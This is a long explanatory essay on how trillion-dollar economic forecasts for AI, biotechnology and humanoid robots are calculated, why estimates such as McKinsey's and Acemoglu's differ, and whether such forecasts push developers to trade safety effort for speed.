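# How Economic Forecasts for AI, Biotechnology and Robotics Affect the Speed and Safety of Development

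## From a published number to a development decision

Economic forecasts for technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and robotics are estimates of how much each could add to the economy, usually in dollars a year. Consultancies, banks, companies and governments publish them. Investors use them to judge what to fund, and officials use them to argue for subsidies, strategies and rules. One worry is that when a technology is forecast to be worth trillions, the companies building it may hurry and take less care over its dangers.

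The consulting firm McKinsey's June 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* projected that systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or computer code, could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. McKinsey reached this total by estimating the dollar value of specific uses, such as answering customer queries. About 75 percent of it came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

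Economic potential is the value a technology could create if people applied it wherever it is useful. The range therefore assumes that every suitable business already uses the tools, and it gives no date for reaching that point. Michael Chui, a partner at the McKinsey Global Institute, said that generative AI and other technologies could in theory transform 60 to 70 percent of the time people spend working, and that getting there "could take years". Much of the value would go to the businesses that use the tools and to their customers, so the range is not an estimate of what AI companies will earn.

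Press coverage left out most of this within days. O'Sullivan (2023), in *AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*, wrote that the global AI market "could soon rake in" between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion annually, with generative AI contributing up to $4.4 trillion. "Rake in" presents potential value as industry revenue, and "soon" implies a timeframe that the forecast did not give.

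### Four quantities that headlines confuse

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can be. A country has one million customer-service agents, each costing an employer $50,000 a year. A company sells an assistant that drafts their replies. It saves 30 percent of an agent's time, worth $15,000 a year, and costs $3,000 a year per agent. After a few years, employers have bought assistants like it for 200,000 agents, and this company has made a quarter of those sales.

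| Quantity | What it counts | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic potential | Time saved if every agent used such an assistant | 1,000,000 × $15,000 | $15 billion |
| Total addressable market | The company's revenue if it served every possible customer | 1,000,000 × $3,000 | $3 billion |
| Addition to GDP | Extra output, if half of the time actually saved goes into other paid work | 200,000 × $15,000 × ½ | $1.5 billion |
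| Company revenue | What the company's own customers pay it | 50,000 × $3,000 | $150 million |

The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, and all four are correct.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of what a country produces in a year, and saved time raises it only if somebody uses that time to produce something. If employers dismissed the agents and the agents found no other work, output per worker would rise and GDP would not. Economists therefore often look at total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year and a McKinsey projection of up to 3.4 points. The McKinsey figure includes other technologies as well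 as generative AI, so the two are not directly comparable.

Building AI also adds to GDP, even if nobody becomes more productive by using it. National accounts record capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and factories) as investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports three quarters in which US private fixed investment grew at annualised rates of 7.1, 4.4 and 1.0 percent. Spending on information technology contributed 7.6, 4.5 and 1.3 percentage points, so investment would have shrunk without it. National accounts subtract imported chips from GDP again, as they do all imports. A forecast that brings forward the construction of data centres can therefore produce some of the growth it predicted, at least while construction lasts.

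Of the four quantities, total addressable market is the easiest to inflate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, defines it as the annual revenue a company could theoretically generate with 100 percent of the relevant market, and the company chooses which market is relevant. The seller in the example could argue that its assistant will one day replace the agents and claim their whole wage bill, $50 billion, which is more than three times the economic potential. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did roughly this in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, the filing implied an opportunity of $40 trillion, the value of the work knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which, even doubled to cover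 a full year, is less than a thousandth of that opportunity.

Forecasts are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports a forecast by the research firm IDC that AI will have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion, which Anthropic cited as probably too low. That total is cumulative through 2031, while McKinsey's $4.4 trillion is for a single year.

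### The chain of links

A published number can affect safety only through people's decisions. The argument that it does so has six steps:

1. A consultancy, bank, company or government publishes a forecast.
2. Investors, managers or officials believe it, at least enough to change what they expect to gain.
3. Money or policy follows, in the form of funding, capital expenditure, subsidies or lighter rules.
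4. Rival companies or countries respond by trying not to fall behind.
5. Development and release speed up.
6. Safety effort, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that developers spend on finding and reducing harms before and after release, falls or rises.

A forecast can influence even investors who doubt it, because they consider expected return, the gain they anticipate weighted by its probability. If an investor gives their own estimate of a market a 90% chance of being right and a forecast ten times larger a 10% chance, the market size they expect is 1.9 times their own estimate. Investors also differ in how they treat forecasts. Alex Brunicki, an investor at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that professionals build their own cash-flow models and treat a figure like Anthropic's as a kind of mission statement, while small investors are more likely to take it at face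 value.

Investors may put money into a technology even if they don't believe the forecasts for it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, lists several reasons why a price can be high, including large expected cash flows and "self-referential" expectations of resale. Someone who buys to resell only needs to expect that other people will pay more next year. The sums are large whatever the motive, and the study cites a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital expenditure in 2026.

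The easiest step to see in the news is one company responding to another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the AI community to slow the release of new capabilities. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless launched its Opus 5.5 model in September 2026 to counter the momentum of its competitor, OpenAI. This is decent evidence of rivalry, but it doesn't show that a market forecast influenced the launch.

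A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes expected productivity as affecting present investment, which pays for infrastructure that shapes what the technology can do. Companies may then automate more to justify what they have already spent. The standard precedent is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The American semiconductor industry used it as a planning baseline, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). This forecast was mostly beneficial because it let chipmakers, investors and governments plan around the same dates.

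### Why safety effort could fall or rise

Larger forecasts may reduce safety by making delay more expensive. Suppose a month's lead over competitors is worth one percent of a market. Spending that month on extra testing costs $10 million in a market of $1 billion and $10 billion in a market of $1 trillion, though the tests themselves may be much the same. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that careful firms risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so a company's own accounts understate them. Economists study this competitive pressure with race models, mathematical models in which rivals choose how fast to develop and the first to finish gains most. A believable forecast in effect raises the winner's gain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier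 AI*, uses the term hazard externality for the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores.

But a bigger market also gives a company more to lose. If an accident gets its product banned, the company forfeits $10 billion of future sales in a large market and a few million in a small one, so a manager who wants more testing can cite the same forecast as one who wants an early launch. Customers also push for safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies have a reason to pay for safety training because they bear the cost of such errors. Competition among them generally makes them spend more on it than would maximise the industry's combined profit.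 The supplier may still spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit.

Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophes, which much of the disagreement is about. Developers have a reason to prevent harms that would lose them sales, and a stronger one as the market grows, but they have much less reason to prevent harms to strangers unless a law or a court intervenes. A forecast might help here too, since officials who expect a technology to be enormous may regulate it earlier.

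Whether safety spending has fallen also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or as a share of the budget. For example, a developer might spend $100 million a year, 10 percent of it on safety. After investors read an exciting forecast, the budget might grow to $1 billion, with 4 percent going to safety. Safety spending would quadruple, from $10 million to $40 million, but its share would drop by more than half. Which figure matters depends on whether a more capable product needs more safety work. If it does, users could be worse off after the increase.

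### Common causes

Forecasts and investment can rise together without either causing the other. McKinsey's 2023 report followed half a year in which, by the firm's account, workers from marketing to product design had been discovering what generative AI could do for them. Investors and rival companies could see the same thing. An impressive new system leads consultants to raise their estimates, shareholders to buy and competitors to hire within the same few months. The estimates would then correlate closely with investment even if no investor had read them. Investment can also influence forecasts, since a company that has already committed billions to data centres has a motive to publish a large number.

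Stock-market research gives some idea of how much of a rise in share prices real progress can explain. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, removed the part of share prices explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, then tested whether the remainder grew explosively. It did in the dot-com boom, mainly between December 1999 and March 2000. They found no explosive growth in the remainder during the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, which fits the view that prices were following the technology.

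Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a boom can itself raise the technology measures used in the adjustment. A company that receives money because of a forecast spends it on computers and files patents, so subtracting the effect of computers and patents also subtracts some of the effect of the forecast. A bubble that still appears after the adjustment is therefore convincing, but not finding one is weaker evidence that hype played no part.

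The same problem arises in studying safety effort. If a new model turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software, its developer can expect more revenue and will probably also spend more on safeguards. Both would rise because of the model's capability, without the forecast causing either. Researchers need a change in expected returns that is unrelated to the technology. They can create one by random assignment or find one, such as a law that raises what drug companies earn from one group of patients but not from others.

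### What each kind of evidence can test

Theory can help explain the later part of the chain, in which rivals' responses affect the speed and safety of development. A race model can show that incentives lead developers to hurry, and which assumptions that result requires. It cannot show that anyone believed a forecast, and it may leave out changes in safety effort. Gan's model, for example, holds safety effort fixed and lets only the speed of research vary.

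Information experiments are the natural tool for studying belief. Researchers show randomly chosen people a fact or forecast and compare their plans with those of people who did not see it. Merritt and colleagues recruited about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and gave each of them one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, drawing partly on 2023 reports by McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, another covered the loss of jobs to AI, and the third was a neutral control. The managers then answered questions about their plans for AI and for hiring. Random assignment deals with the common-cause problem. However, the study records only what managers intend to do, and these managers buy and use AI but do not develop it.

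Other experiments put people into an artificial race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback. The experiment tests how people react to a rival who takes risks. The researchers varied the size of the risk and kept the competition the same, so it does not show whether a larger prize would make players more reckless.

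Statistical studies of past investment can track actual spending. Drug development suits them best because it has long records and some laws that changed expected returns for reasons unrelated to the investment decisions being studied. These studies test how expected returns affect investment and, in some cases, how competition affects speed or quality. Applying the results to AI requires judgement, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval before sale and most software does not.

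Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, publish prospectuses, safety policies and test results. These documents can show that a company used a forecast to raise money, or how it describes its safety work, but not what it would have done if the forecast had been smaller. Case reports on self-driving cars, robots and gene therapy give more detail about individual decisions, such as managers skipping a test while a competitor was catching up. These reports are the most vivid evidence on the final step but also the most selective, because investigators seldom write about companies that hurried and had no accident.

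## How the trillion-dollar estimates are calculated

Consultants usually list the uses of a technology, estimate the value of each and add them up. Bank analysts tend to follow a product, such as a robot, and multiply the number they expect companies to sell by a price. Economists who study growth start with the tasks people do at work and estimate how many will get cheaper, and by how much. The arithmetic is simple in each case, so most of the disagreement comes from a few inputs.

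### Adding up uses

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* values 63 use cases, or specific applications of the technology, across 16 business functions. It mostly estimates what share of a function's cost generative AI could save and multiplies that share by what companies worldwide spend on the function. It estimates a gain of 30 to 45 percent of current costs in customer operations, so every $100 billion that companies spend there adds $30 billion to $45 billion to the total. The 63 use cases add up to $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. McKinsey compares this with the United Kingdom's 2021 GDP of $3.1 trillion.

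A list like this misses most of the small jobs for which people use AI, such as drafting an email or summarising a meeting. McKinsey therefore ran a second analysis that started from workers. Its analysts split about 850 occupations in 47 countries, covering some 80 percent of the world's workforce, into 20 or 30 activities each and judged which of these the technology could do. They valued the time saved at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year, which already includes the 63 use cases. The $25.6 trillion reported in headlines is the top of that range plus the top of a separate estimate, $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion, for older kinds of AI such as software that predicts demand, so generative AI accounts for only about a third of it.

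The firm's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, had already applied the use-case method to biotechnology in 2020. Its report *The Bio Revolution* compiled about 400 use cases, from gene therapies to lab-grown meat, and estimated their direct economic impact at $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Health accounts for $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion of that, farming and food for $0.8 trillion to $1.2 trillion, consumer products for $0.2 trillion to $0.8 trillion, and materials and energy for $0.2 trillion to $0.3 trillion. These four add up to $1.7 trillion to $3.6 trillion, so the rest must come from rounding and smaller uses.

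The generative AI range assumes full adoption and has no date, while the biotechnology range is for ten to 20 years ahead. The biotechnology range covers only applications that are scientifically feasible today and that McKinsey thought companies could sell profitably by 2050. McKinsey also estimated that about 70 percent of the biotechnology potential could depend on whether consumers, society and regulators accept the products. Without that 70 percent, $0.6 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year would remain.

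Adding up use cases gives a gross figure, the benefit to whoever uses the technology. Estimating the gain for the whole economy requires several subtractions. Companies have to pay for the software, train their staff and check the output. Some of the benefit is only a transfer between companies. For example, an AI system that writes better advertisements for one shoe company may win customers from another, and if every shoe company buys one, total shoe sales may barely rise. New products also displace old ones. When a lab-grown steak replaces one from a cow, the economy gains only the difference in cost and quality, even though the full price counts as sales.

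The total of $2 trillion to $4 trillion also includes no deduction for harms. *The Bio Revolution* warns that accidents could have major consequences, that organisms engineered to spread through wild populations can be hard to control, and that cheap gene-editing kits make misuse easier. McKinsey wrote that such risks could outweigh the benefits of a particular application. Deducting them would require estimates of their probability and cost, and both are very uncertain. A 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing $10 trillion would reduce the total by $100 billion a year, while a 10 percent chance would reduce it by $1 trillion, a quarter to half of it.

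McKinsey sells advice to companies that are deciding whether and how to adopt these technologies, so it benefits from large estimates. It can reasonably respond that it labels the figures as potential and describes the full potential of biotechnology as "a long way off". It also argues that the totals could be too low, because its list of uses can include only those that somebody has already thought of. A list of internet uses drawn up in 1995 would have missed a great deal. The list is probably more useful to a manager than the total, because it shows which departments to look at first.

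### Multiplying robots by prices

Humanoid robots have arms, legs and hands so that they can work in places designed for people. They had few buyers when banks began to forecast their sales. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) estimated a market of $5 trillion by 2050, with about 1 billion robots in use.

The bank first estimates the number of robots. It expects about 930 million in industrial and commercial work and 80 million in homes. For American homes, it assumes at most one robot per household and ownership that rises with income, from 3 percent of households earning between $50,000 and $75,000 a year to 33 percent of those earning above $200,000. It then estimates prices. A humanoid cost around $200,000 in high-income countries in 2024, and the bank expects that price to fall to $150,000 by 2028 and reach $50,000 in 2050. Poorer countries may buy more from cheaper Chinese suppliers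 and could pay as little as $15,000.

The annual revenue from keeping a billion robots in use depends on how many robots people buy each year, and therefore on how long each robot lasts. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) gives a more exact revenue figure of $4.7 trillion a year, or about $4,700 for each robot in use. If all of that were spent on replacements, a $50,000 robot would last between 10 and 11 years and a $15,000 robot just over three. Doubling the working life would halve the revenue. Morgan Stanley's public summary doesn't give a working life, and the bank offers the full report through its representatives and financial advisers.

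By May 2026, the estimate for 2050 had grown to $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026), but the forecast was still for 1 billion robots, with 302.3 million of them in China. The increase therefore comes from higher revenue per robot, now about $7,500 a year. Higher prices, shorter robot lifespans or a wider definition of the market could explain this. The 2025 summary is unclear about the definition, including supply chains, repair and maintenance in the $5 trillion in one place and adding them on top in another.

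CnTechPost calls the $7.5 trillion a total addressable market, but it is closer to a sales forecast. In its 2025 model, the bank did not count every possible customer and assumed that only about 10 percent of American households would own a humanoid. A sales forecast is a bolder claim than an estimate of potential because it can turn out to be wrong.

Nearly all of the forecast depends on what happens after 2035. The bank expected 13 million humanoids in use by then, so reaching a billion by 2050 would take growth of about 34 percent a year for 15 years. It started 2026 expecting Chinese companies to ship 14,000 humanoids that year, doubled this to 28,000 in January, and by June expected 50,000, according to The Next Web (2026). It raised the forecast because robots had moved from demonstrations to commercial use faster than it expected. The bank's forecast for the current year more than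 tripled within six months, which suggests that its 2050 figure could be far off in either direction.

*Humanoid robots* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, estimated a smaller market for 2050 than Morgan Stanley did, with a baseline of $2 trillion and an optimistic case of $4 trillion. These figures count only sales by the companies that make the finished robots. For 2035 the range was $300 billion to $750 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 per robot, even the 2035 baseline would mean sales of 10 million robots in that year alone, close to the 13 million that Morgan Stanley expected to be in use in total. Roland Berger therefore seems to expect a faster start than Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025.

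The economic case for the robots relies on a projected operating cost of $2 an hour, which depends heavily on how many hours they run. If a $50,000 robot runs 5,000 hours a year for five years, its purchase price alone comes to $2 an hour, before power, repairs and supervision. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, the purchase price comes to $5 an hour.

Neither company's total measures what robots would add to the economy. A factory that buys a robot may stop paying a worker or cancel an order for another machine, and neither company subtracts that lost spending. Roland Berger warns that there are "very few productive use cases" today, that suppliers and regulation trail the hardware by three to five years, and that safety standards are ill-suited to places where people work alongside robots. Morgan Stanley cautioned investors in 2026 that the industry could face excessive competition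 soon and excess capacity later.

Both firms also have something to sell. Roland Berger tells car makers and component suppliers that they have little time to take a position, asks how they could earn money from humanoids, and requests their contact details in exchange for the full study. Morgan Stanley earns money when clients invest. *The robots are coming* (Jonas, 2025) presented the bank's robot research to customers of its retail broker, E*Trade, under a subtitle about "investment potential". According to Maliarenko's *$25 trillion in revenue*, Adam Jonas, the analyst who led the humanoid forecast, also estimated that the whole robotics sector could bring in $25 trillion of revenue by 2050.

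### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built his estimate from tasks, using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the task's share of GDP multiplied by the proportional cost saving. If a task makes up 5 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5 percent. Acemoglu needed four inputs to apply this to AI.

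1. **Exposed work, 20 percent.** A study led by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI had the model GPT-4 rate more than 19,000 work tasks by how much of each AI, or software built on it, could do. Acemoglu discarded every task in which AI would affect half of the activities or fewer. He weighted the rest by wages, which gave 20 percent.
2. **Profitable to automate within ten years, 23 percent.** AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than a person. The only usable estimate Acemoglu found was for computer vision, software that interprets images. He applied it to all exposed work and conceded that this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying 20 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.
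3. **Labour cost saving, 27 percent.** This is the average of two experiments. In one, people with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40 percent faster. In the other, customer-service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster.
4. **Labour's share of costs, 53.5 percent.** Tasks also use computers, buildings and other capital, so a 27 percent saving on labour lowers the total cost by 14.4 percent.

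The productivity gain over ten years is then 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 percent. Acemoglu put this at around 0.064 percentage points a year. The often-quoted figure of 0.07 probably comes from his first draft, whose abstract gave a maximum of 0.71 percent over ten years, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows. The formula gives exactly 0.71 percent with a labour share of 57 percent and the other inputs unchanged.

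Higher productivity also leads companies to buy more equipment, which raises output further. Acemoglu assumed that capital would grow in proportion and multiplied the productivity gain by about 1.75, which gives 1.16 percent more GDP after ten years.

He then argued that even 0.66 percent was probably too high. The experiments covered what he called easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple route to it, such as boiling an egg. His example of a hard task was diagnosing a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context and people may never learn whether they found it. Using GPT-4, he classed about 73 percent of the exposed work as easy. He had no data on hard tasks, so he assumed a labour saving of 7 percent for them, half the gain in the customer-service experiment. This lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. He also left out the cost of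 reorganising companies around a new technology. By one estimate he cites, the need to reorganise can delay the gains from digital technologies for 20 years or more.

Other omissions could make the estimate too low. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI would speed up science and invention over the ten years, as well as any productive new kinds of work it might create. Economists who expect very fast growth usually expect it to come from these sources, so his method cannot show whether they are right.

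Unlike the consultancies, Acemoglu tried to estimate the harm from AI. He used an earlier experiment in which college students said on average that they would need $53 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would pay $19 to get everyone in their social network off the platform. Acemoglu took this to mean that each $53 of revenue comes with $19 of net harm to users, or 36 cents per dollar. He applied this ratio to businesses and activities that AI might expand in harmful ways, including social media, digital advertising and cyberattacks, which he put at about 2 percent of American GDP. The resulting harm is 0.72 percent of GDP, though the article prints 0.072 percent, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. If 0.72 percent were right, the harm would be slightly larger than the 0.66 percent productivity gain. Acemoglu called the attempt "extremely preliminary", and it depends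 on treating much of today's digital advertising as manipulation.

### Why Acemoglu and McKinsey are so far apart

Much of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year and McKinsey's 3.4 exists because the two figures measure different things. McKinsey's figure is for labour productivity, or output per hour of work, and it includes technologies other than generative AI. For generative AI alone, McKinsey estimated 0.1 to 0.6 points a year through 2040, depending on how quickly companies adopt it and whether workers use the freed time for something else. If people work the same hours, Acemoglu's 1.16 percent rise in GDP adds about 0.12 points a year to labour productivity growth, which is near the bottom of McKinsey's range.

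A gap remains among the highest estimates, and Acemoglu's inputs are old. The experiments behind his 27 percent used ChatGPT-3.5 and other early systems, and the share of work he counted as exposed depended on where the line was drawn. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of very rapid AI adoption, uses a range of 40 to 80 percent for the share of tasks that AI could automate, based partly on the same OpenAI study from which Acemoglu got 20 percent. The table shows how changing one input affects his result when the other three stay at their 2024 values.

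| Input changed | From | To | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Labour saving, adding an experiment on programmers | 27% | 36% | 0.89% |
| Profitable share, if computing costs fall quickly | 23% | 30% | 0.87% |
| Exposed work, low end of the 2026 range | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Exposed work, high end of the 2026 range | 20% | 80% | 2.7% |
| Labour saving, if AI does the work with no labour at all | 27% | 100% | 2.5% |
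| Profitable share, if AI pays off in all exposed work | 23% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Exposed work, if AI could affect every task | 20% | 100% | 3.3% |

Changing only one input cannot produce McKinsey's upper figure of 3.4 percentage points a year. With the other three inputs unchanged, the gain would be only 3.3 percent over the whole decade even if AI could affect every task in the economy. Several inputs would have to rise together, and better AI could plausibly cause that, since a more capable and cheaper system affects more tasks, is cost-effective in more of them and saves more labour in each.

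*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (December 2025) used a version of Acemoglu's formula and estimated a gain 30 times as large as his. It measured how much faster people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with more capable models, extended the trend five years ahead, and used the result, a productivity boost of 175.1 percent, as the average for the decade. Multiplying this by the share of tasks (19.9 percent) and labour's share of costs (57 percent) gives a gain of about 19.9 percent over ten years.

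That calculation makes a serious error by entering a productivity boost where Acemoglu's formula needs a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. Someone who is 175 percent more productive produces 2.75 times as much per hour, so each piece of work takes 36 percent of the original time, a saving of 64 percent. Multiplying 175.1 percent by the 57 percent labour share instead implies an overall cost saving of 99.8 percent, which would make the work almost free, including the computers it runs on. Using 64 percent lowers the estimated gain to about 7 percent over the decade. The true figure under these assumptions is probably somewhat higher, since people would buy more of whatever became cheaper.

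The re-estimate also has no separate input for whether automation would be profitable. Putting back Acemoglu's 23 percent would reduce the 7 percent to less than 2 percent. That reduction is probably too large, because the 23 percent described image-reading software at older prices, but some reduction is still necessary. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* lists several costs that keep companies from using AI for everything it can do, including checking the output, liability for mistakes and fitting the software into existing systems.

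Acemoglu's formula gives McKinsey's top figure only if the economy changes a great deal. If AI could affect 80 percent of work, companies found it profitable in 70 percent of those cases, and it saved 64 percent of the labour each time, productivity would rise by about 19 percent in ten years. Allowing for extra capital at Acemoglu's rate raises this to 34 percent, or about 3.4 points a year. Within a decade, companies would be using AI or other automation for more than half of all work, and that work would need only about a third of the labour it needs now. McKinsey's top figure is reasonable for anyone who expects this much change, but even the middle of its range will seem too high to those who expect slow adoption.

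Multiplying shares by savings, as Hulten's theorem does, is accurate for small improvements, when the rest of the economy hardly changes, but becomes less reliable for larger ones. With large improvements, the tasks that AI cannot do start to limit the overall gain. If a new drug needs two years in the laboratory and eight years of trials and review, instant laboratory work saves only two years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by the economist Charles Jones on these "weak links", which he argues could prevent the faster growth that people expect from automating production and research.

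It is unclear how long the weak links would last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which economic growth can accelerate without limit despite these weak links, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In that model, AI can improve the process of invention, which Acemoglu's ten-year estimate excludes by assumption.

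## Whether the predicted gains have arrived

Most of the estimates in the last section are too recent to check or give no date for the gains. A few older ones, from the same firm as the generative AI figures, were for 2025.

### Estimates for 2025

The McKinsey Global Institute's 2013 report *Disruptive technologies* estimated the combined potential impact of 12 technologies, from mobile internet to energy storage, at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year in 2025. Four of the 12 overlap with AI, biotechnology and robotics.

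| Technology | 2013 estimate for 2025, per year | Closest measure of what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of knowledge work | $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion | Perhaps $0.7 trillion, extrapolating from a survey of American companies |
| Advanced robotics | $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion | 5 million factory robots, when the estimate needed 15 million to 25 million |
| Next-generation genomics | $0.7 trillion to $1.6 trillion | None, because most of the value was longer and healthier lives |
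| Autonomous vehicles | $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion | Robotaxis in some cities, with no worldwide figure for their value |

Robot forecasts are the easiest to check because a trade body counts robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025 to a record 5 million, and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year. At 9 percent a year, the number in use would pass 15 million, the bottom of the institute's range, in 2038.

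Service robots, which do jobs such as cleaning and delivery, are further behind. The institute's estimate was based on 2.5 million to 8 million of them by 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped that year, 24 percent more than in 2024. If shipments had grown at that rate every year since 2021, the five-year total would be about 850,000, a third of the low end of the institute's range. The 2013 estimate also covered robots in homes and operating theatres, and each robot might be worth more than the institute assumed, but a third of the robots are unlikely to have produced the whole predicted gain.

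For knowledge work, the best evidence is a survey of American finance chiefs (described below), which implies that AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.6 percent in 2025. The same gain across a world economy of roughly $115 trillion would be about $0.7 trillion, around an eighth of the low end of the estimate. This crude calculation assumes that the rest of the world gained as much as the United States, which is probably too generous, and ignores benefits to people who use AI outside work.

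The institute deserves credit for naming the automation of knowledge work as one of the largest opportunities nine years before ChatGPT appeared, but it got the date wrong. McKinsey's 2023 estimate of the value of the working time that generative AI could save, $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year, is about the same size as the 2013 estimate but doesn't include a date for reaching it.

### Why "potential" is hard to score

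The McKinsey Global Institute's web page for the 2013 report calls the total a "potential economic impact" and adds that it is "neither predictive nor comprehensive". An article by the institute about the same research left out those qualifications and said that the impact of the 12 technologies "will reach $14-33 trillion by 2025". An estimate of potential is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast like this one, because its publisher can always reply that the opportunity was there and companies failed to take it.

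The same article predicted that consumers would get much of the value, often a significant majority. National accounts miss a lot of this, such as the time a free map saves a driver. So when the predicted trillions don't appear in the statistics, the cause could be slow adoption, unmeasured benefits or an estimate that was too high, and the published total isn't enough to tell which. The problem is worst for genomics, because its estimated value depends on the price an analyst puts on an extra year of healthy life.

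An estimate can be checked only if it gives a date and a quantity that somebody records, such as robots in use or a company's sales. A range with a probability is better still, because about 80 percent of a forecaster's 80 percent ranges should contain the actual figure.

In 2021 McKinsey revisited its 2015 estimate that the Internet of Things, meaning machines and sensors connected to the internet, could be worth $3.9 trillion to $11.1 trillion a year in 2025. It estimated that users had captured $1.6 trillion of value in 2020, at the low end of its earlier scenarios, and cut the range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion. Its new range for 2030 was $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion, with a top figure higher than the one it had originally given for 2025. McKinsey produced the $1.6 trillion estimate itself, with much the same method, so this check was not independent.

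### Forecasts of drug sales

Drug sales are a fairer test of forecasters because companies report them. Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts study finds they're mostly wrong* describes an October 2013 study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, in which McKinsey researchers compared 1,700 analyst forecasts with the sales of 260 drugs launched between 2002 and 2011. More than 60 percent of the forecasts were over 40 percent too high or too low. A sizable number were more than 160 percent too high, equivalent to forecasting over $260 million for a drug that sold $100 million.

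These drugs all reached the market, so regulators had approved them and the analysts knew what the drugs did. Someone forecasting humanoid robot sales in 2050 has neither advantage and should expect larger errors. In a forecast for a whole industry, errors about individual products partly cancel out, unless every product's forecast depends on the same assumption, such as how quickly customers adopt the technology. Most of the trillion-dollar totals depend on such an assumption.

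A commenter on *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*, a forum post about the study, said the forecasters were apparently sell-side analysts, who work for the banks and brokers that sell shares. The commenter had never seen anyone praise these analysts for accuracy and would have found drug companies' internal projections more interesting. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence of how drug companies choose what to develop. But sell-side analysts are the right people to study for published forecasts, and they also produced Morgan Stanley's robot forecasts.

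Drug companies at least get regular feedback. *Pharmaceutical forecasting*, the consultancy Group H's response to the study, recommends simple models that record every assumption, so that forecasters can revise them quickly when new information arrives. The published summaries of AI and robot forecasts rarely give enough detail for an outsider to revise those forecasts.

### What companies report so far

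The most direct evidence on gains that are still arriving comes from surveys of executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 chief executives, finance chiefs and other executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, using samples designed to represent each country's businesses. Around 70 percent of companies use AI, but over 80 percent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years.

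Most of this use is light. More than two thirds of the executives regularly use AI themselves, but the average is 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter don't use it at all. A person who saves a third of the time on 1.5 hours of work gains half an hour a week, or a little over 1 percent of a 40-hour week.

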